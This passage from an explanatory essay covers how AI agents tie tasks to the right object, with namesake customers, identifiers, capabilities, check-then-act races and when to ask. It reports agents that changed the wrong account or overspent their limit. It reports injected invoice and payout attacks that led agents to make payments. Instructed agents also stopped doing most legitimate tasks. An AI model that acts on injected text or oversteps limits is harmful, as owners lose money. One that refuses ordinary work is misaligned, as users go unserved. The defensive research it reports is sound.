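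The last version of the tool doesn't return any account until the agent supplies a street that matches one of them. With a truthful customer, it can't return the namesake's account, so the two zeros follow from its design. What the experiment measured was whether agents could still do their work, and they completed as many tasks as when there was no namesake. (A stranger who knows the customer's street would get through as well, so a real shop would still need authentication.)

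This comes close to the repair test, in which only the binding changes. The model, the customer's request and the shop's rules stayed the same, but the tool now led the agent to the right account. The completion rate rose from 12 to 67 per cent, which suggests that the binding was at fault rather than the agents' goals or knowledge of how to handle orders.

The researchers also tried telling the agent that other customers might match, so a name and postcode were not enough to identify someone. The two newest models stopped changing the wrong account, but they also stopped completing most tasks. When no other customer in the shop had the same name, they completed 2 of 80 tasks, down from 67 without the instructions.

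A search that returns only the first match is probably uncommon outside benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues had a model read the code of 418 lookup tools that agents use. Only four clearly returned a single match when several records could fit, and three of those belonged to benchmarks. About 40 per cent of the tools from working software that limit their results did not indicate when they had left records out, but nearly all of these returned at least ten records, so two customers with the same name would both appear.

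## Ways to tie a goal to the object it is meant for

A principal can make clear which object an instruction refers to by describing it in more detail. In the simulated shop, a name and postcode matched two customers, and adding a street singled out one. A principal can also rely on a causal link to the object, show the object to the agent, or tell the agent to go by what the principal meant. Each of these four methods can succeed or fail in the two-box example.

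Suppose the laboratory orders the robot to destroy "the box that arrived on Tuesday". If only box A came that day, a robot that has never seen either box can find it, even after somebody rearranges the shelf. If both came on Tuesday, the description fits both, and a robot that picks one at random scores −45 on average. The robot also depends on the delivery log, so somebody must already have matched the log entries to the right boxes.

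A causal link can tie a goal to an object without a description. The robot can watch a technician put the spoiled batch into box A and keep its camera on that box until the arm comes down, even while somebody shuffles a dozen identical boxes. The link breaks if the robot turns away to fetch a tool. It may then turn back to the wrong box, and nothing about the boxes would reveal the mistake. Tracking also works only if the robot started with the right box.

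Tracking one particular object can be too strict when any suitable object would do. Schoppers and Shu (1996), in *Generalizing Indexical-Functional Reference*, discuss agents with goals such as picking up any red block. An agent that has fixed on one red block may treat another as an obstacle, even though either would work. Schoppers and Shu made choosing a referent an explicit action, so designers can allow or forbid switching objects. The robot should be allowed to switch when it fetches a chair from a stack, but not when it destroys vaccine.

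The technician can show the robot its target by tapping box A and saying "Destroy this." This works even if the box has no name and isn't in any log. But if A and B are on the same tray, the robot may interpret "this" as the tray, and it scores −90 if it crushes the tray with both boxes on it. The technician is relying on the robot to already know what kind of thing she is showing it. Teaching a goal by labelled examples has the same difficulty.

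Deference can correct mistakes in the other three. If the technician says "box B" by mistake while holding the failed test report for A, a robot that tries to work out what she meant has a reason to question her words. Deference fails if she has mistaken B for A, because she then means both "this box" and "the spoiled one" without knowing that they are different boxes. If she has gone home, the robot may have nobody to ask. It also has to know whose intentions count, which may depend on whether it serves a person or an office.

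### Identifiers

Engineers often use a unique identifier instead. The laboratory prints the number 0417 on box A, which holds the spoiled batch, and orders the robot to destroy 0417. The robot now has the easy task of reading a label, but people still have to look up the batch's number and label the right box, so the mistake can now happen there. If the person who wrote the order copied the number from the next line of the list, the robot will scan box B, find a perfect match and crush it.

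The same identifier can also refer to different objects at different times. *Constraining the Commit Boundary* (Beránek, 2026) gives the example of a supplier code, SUP-041, that a company assigns to one supplier, retires, and later assigns to an unrelated one. A program that assumes equal codes always mean the same supplier would merge the two suppliers' records. Beránek proposes using the code to identify a supplier only within the period for which it was assigned to that supplier. Even a permanent identifier doesn't prove that a particular mention of a company's name refers to the company with that identifier.

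The program behind a tool's name can also change, so that the same name refers to a different tool. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a procedure that tests how the candidate tools behave and selects none if the evidence can't distinguish them. Under its sampling conditions, the procedure is very unlikely to select a tool that behaves wrongly if the right tool is among the candidates. It can't distinguish two tools that behave identically. This hardly matters if the user only cares about behaviour, but outward tests aren't enough for objects such as boxes of vaccine, which can pass every test and still have different contents.

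### References that carry permission

An agent can also damage an object because someone else chose it and the agent's own permissions allowed the action. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a nearly true story about a compiler at a company that sold computer time. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in its home directory, so the company let it write to files there, and these included the billing file. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave that name for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

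The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, but could not specify which one to use for each file. The company first added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy's remedy is a *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write there. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the user supplies one for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file cannot supply a capability for it.

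UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* show how to do this on a modern system. A launcher program with limited permissions opens the output file and passes the open file to the compiler, so the compiler never looks up a name that the user chose. If the user names the billing file, the launcher can't open it and has nothing to pass on.

The compiler wrote to exactly the file the user named, so it did not make a referential error. But capabilities can also prevent referential errors. A robot that mistakes box B for box A also applies A's permission to B. If the laboratory instead issues a code that unlocks the crusher only for box A, and the crusher scans the barcode itself, the crusher will reject box B even if the robot is sure it is box A. This assumes that whoever issued the code chose the right box and that the barcode is on the right box.

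AI agents are prone to Hardy's problem because they read untrusted text while holding their owners' permissions. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and one message contains a request for a payment. The agent forwards the request to a second agent that handles finance, without passing on the restriction that the task is read-only, and the second agent makes the payment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes limiting a chain of delegation to the permissions that all its participants share, which would block the payment.

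An agent may be allowed to use a tool, but not on every object. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined three toolkits for building agents: LangChain (with LangGraph), LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let developers limit which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the account or amount in a call is allowed. In a test with a mock shop, LangChain carried out a call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account. A gate that compared the account with the operator's own list blocked the same call. However, such a list can't catch a mix-up between two entries on it, so an assistant allowed to write to both Alexes can still write to the wrong one.

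*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) comes closer to Hardy's remedy. Before each call, a program outside the model issues a signed token for one action and one resource. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money expires after 30 seconds and works once. The program also traces where the recipient came from and refuses the payment if the only source is untrusted text. With GPT-5.4, none of about 2,000 attacks from two benchmarks succeeded. Whoever writes the rules must identify the trustworthy sources, and if a trusted address book lists both Alexes, the source check accepts either one.

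### Changes between check and use

A reference that correctly identifies an object can come to point to a different one while an agent is deciding what to do. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks a file's permissions by its path, then opens the same path after an attacker has replaced the file with a link to another one. The program can avoid this by using a stable reference to the file itself, or by checking and opening the file in a single operation.

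Web pages create the same risk. Let Bind(*a*, *s*) be the thing that action *a* affects when the page is in state *s*. If the page is in state *s*₁ when the agent looks and *s*₂ when it clicks, the action has changed its target when

Bind(*a*, *s*₁) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*₂).

Jiang and colleagues tested ten browser agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. When something new appeared where an agent had planned to click, the agents that used screen coordinates clicked the wrong thing. Three agents that referred to page elements instead avoided this error. If the element has disappeared, such a reference usually fails rather than selecting something else.

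All ten agents had a limit of $600 but bought a ticket whose price had risen from $500 to $700 while they were planning. They identified the right ticket but had an outdated belief about its price, so a more stable reference wouldn't have helped.

The remedy Jiang and colleagues propose is to record changes to the page during planning, check the record just before acting, and cancel if anything relevant has changed. They added this to one agent and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Without the check, the agent failed in every case at least once. With it, the agent never failed, while a warning in the prompt made no measurable difference. The check can't happen at the same instant as the click, so a gap of about 0.13 seconds remains, compared with about 10 seconds of planning. If a page changes at random, once a minute on average, the chance of a change is

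1 − e^(−10/60) ≈ 15 per cent

in 10 seconds, and about 0.2 per cent in 0.13 seconds. The disadvantage is that harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can also cancel the action.

Gaps between an agent's separate tool calls are harder to deal with. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) found that 56 of 66 tasks included a step that relied on an earlier check. Merging two tools into one operation cut the gap from 1.7 to 0.07 seconds. But three defences together reduced the share of runs with a vulnerable sequence only from 12 to 8 per cent, and automatic detection caught at most a quarter of such sequences. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only two papers on this problem in agents, so there is little evidence beyond these experiments.

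Rechecking also depends on the first check having picked the right object. If the robot mistook box B for box A, box B will still look the same just before the arm moves. A second scan of the barcode would reveal the error, because it compares the box with the order instead of with what the robot last saw.

### When to ask

If *w* is the chance that the robot has the wrong box, crushing it at once is worth 10 − 110*w*. Asking first is worth 9 if the answer settles whether the box is the right one, so asking is better when *w* is above 1/110, or about 0.9 per cent.

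Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general rule. The value of a question is the expected value of the best decision after the answer, minus the value of the best decision now. An agent should ask if this difference exceeds the burden of asking. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966). When *w* is 5 per cent, crushing the box is worth 4.5 and a reliable answer would raise this to 10, so the answer is worth 5.5. When *w* is 50 per cent, the robot does best to leave both boxes alone if it can't ask, which is worth 0, so the answer is worth 10.

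Neither a fixed confidence level nor the score-and-lead gate from the office tasks accounts for what is at stake. Dong and colleagues compared their rule with tuned confidence levels and other methods on tasks that ranged from guessing an animal, worth 1 point, to diagnosing a disease, worth 10. The rule did at least as well as the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But it uses the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, so it can't help when the model is confident but wrong.

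An answer may also leave the question open, as when the technician replies "the one from Tuesday" and both boxes came on Tuesday. If an answer settles the matter with probability *s* and otherwise tells the robot nothing, asking beats crushing the box at once when

*w* > 1/(110*s*).

If only half of the answers make clear which object is meant, the threshold doubles to about 1.8 per cent. Asking a better question, such as "What is the number on the label?", may help more than estimating *w* more carefully.

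The technician may also be wrong. *CAPTURE* (2026) considers an agent that asks at a cost κ and acts on an answer that is wrong with probability ε. Its expected loss is κ + ε, measured in units of one mistake. In the two-box example a mistake costs 110 points and a question costs 1, so κ is 1/110, and a robot that simply obeys the answer should ask rather than act only if

*w* > 1/110 + ε.

If the technician is wrong 5 per cent of the time, *w* has to exceed about 5.9 per cent. But the robot can combine the technician's answer with its own evidence instead of simply obeying it, and leave the boxes alone if the two disagree. The table is for the case where the robot and the technician are each wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently.

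| What the robot does | Average points |
|---|---|
| Crushes the box at once | 4.5 |
| Asks, then crushes whichever box the answer indicates | 3.5 |
| Asks, then crushes the box only if the answer confirms its choice | 7.8 |

Asking the technician and obeying the answer is worse here than not asking. Asking the technician to confirm the agent's choice is much better, because both are wrong in only 0.25 per cent of cases. This advantage disappears if they make the same mistakes, for instance because both rely on a label on the wrong box. It also depends on both meaning the same box when the technician answers.

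The robot's estimate of *w* may also be wrong. If it estimates *w* at 0.5 per cent when *w* is really 5 per cent, it acts and gets 4.5 points instead of the 9 it would have got by asking. If it makes the opposite mistake, it asks and gets 9 instead of 9.45. In this example, overconfidence loses ten times as many points as the opposite mistake, and an unnecessary question can never lose more than 1 point. A laboratory checking the estimate would have to watch the robot make about 330 choices without an error to be 95 per cent confident that it picks the wrong box less than once in 110 attempts.

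Asking first is less useful if the user can easily correct the agent afterwards. Suppose the robot only moves the box to a disposal crate, the technician always inspects the crate before anyone destroys its contents, and correcting a wrong choice subtracts 2 points. Acting is then worth 10 − 2*w*, which is more than asking is worth whenever *w* is below one half.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an agent that decides whether to ask a question by estimating what the user might have meant and simulating the user's answers and later corrections. In a household planning task where users couldn't correct it afterwards, the agent satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of their preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning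 agents generally asked less as their reasoning effort increased. But in the experiment with two reservations, more reasoning made gpt-oss-120b check the second record more often, so developers can't rely on reasoning effort alone to make an agent more careful.

### Recovering from a mix-up

An agent can't begin to recover until something reveals the mistake. In Coradeschi's *Reasoning with Misperception*, an agent can detect a misperception if it leads to a contradiction, and then constructs alternative, consistent descriptions of the situation. If a robot remembers a broken seal on box A and sees an intact one on the box in front of it, either this isn't box A or the robot is wrong about a seal. If the boxes match in everything the robot recorded, no contradiction arises. Coradeschi also proves that an agent can save computation by delaying the revision for some steps and still get similar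 results, though a robot about to crush a box can't wait that long.

Two agents may also discover that they meant different objects. Researchers modelled this in 1996 for agents that encounter unfamiliar objects and have to describe them because they have no agreed names for them. In the model, the agents recover by revising their beliefs, without having to reason explicitly about each other's beliefs.

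For example, boxes A and B are both dented, and one robot tells another that "the dented box" is spoiled. It means A, but the second robot thinks it means B. When the first robot reports that it has taken the dented box to the incinerator, the second can still see B on the shelf. It can then give up the belief that the message was about B, remove "spoiled" from B's record, and keep what it saw of B. This works only if the second robot stored what it heard separately from what it saw.

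The second robot could also ask which box the first one meant. Hirst, McRoy and colleagues (1994), in *Repairing conversational misunderstandings and non-understandings*, modelled how speakers who notice a problem work together to identify the referent. One of their two models covers cases in which both speakers know the object, and the other covers cases such as giving directions. Asking takes longer than revising beliefs alone, but the second robot doesn't have to guess which of its beliefs to give up.

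An agent that corrects a binding should also check what it has already done using the wrong one. For example, an assistant that finds it has sent a contract to the wrong Alex should check the meetings it arranged and the notes it filed under that name, because the same mix-up may have affected them.

### Evidence for a lasting change

A mix-up is especially hard to undo once it is in the records an agent searches. In one of Beránek's examples, Acme Cloud is a brand of Acme Global, and Acme AI, Inc. is a separate startup. An agent guesses that Acme Cloud and Acme AI are the same and searches for evidence. It finds three items that seem to support the guess, but all three come from one promotional announcement. If the agent merges the records, everything it later learns about either one will go into the same entry.

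Beránek proposes to separate evidence that is good enough for reasoning from evidence that is good enough for a lasting change:

1. New material goes into quarantine. If the system finds no conflict with what it already holds, the agent may reason with the material, but it remains marked as unverified.
2. When the agent proposes a merge, a supervising program uses fixed rules to determine which claims must be true, such as that both records concern the same legal entity. The agent can't substitute an easier claim.
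3. Evidence supports a claim only after a separate check of its bearing on that claim. The agent's confidence doesn't count, and items with the same recorded origin don't count as independent.
4. If the evidence is insufficient or conflicting, the merge has to wait. If no reviewer is available, it stays on hold.
5. At the moment of the merge, the program checks that the records, evidence and rules haven't changed since it approved the merge.

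By this standard, the robot's guess that it is facing box A justifies walking over and scanning the barcode, but not crushing the box. Splitting a merged record also requires evidence, because the two records may describe the same company even if the merge was unjustified.

Nobody has built or tested the system. Its guarantee depends on seven assumptions, including that the rules state the right conditions for identity, that the check on evidence is sound, and that every relevant change goes through the supervising program. The system doesn't prevent the agent from guessing wrong or from searching in a way that favours that guess, and it can't detect that three items share an origin if nobody recorded the origin.

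The proposal could also delay many correct merges, as the gate delayed correct actions in the office tasks, so Beránek plans to count unnecessary delays as well as false merges. The planned test also includes an otherwise identical system with conventional rules, to check whether Beránek's way of deriving the rules has any benefit beyond that of the gate itself.
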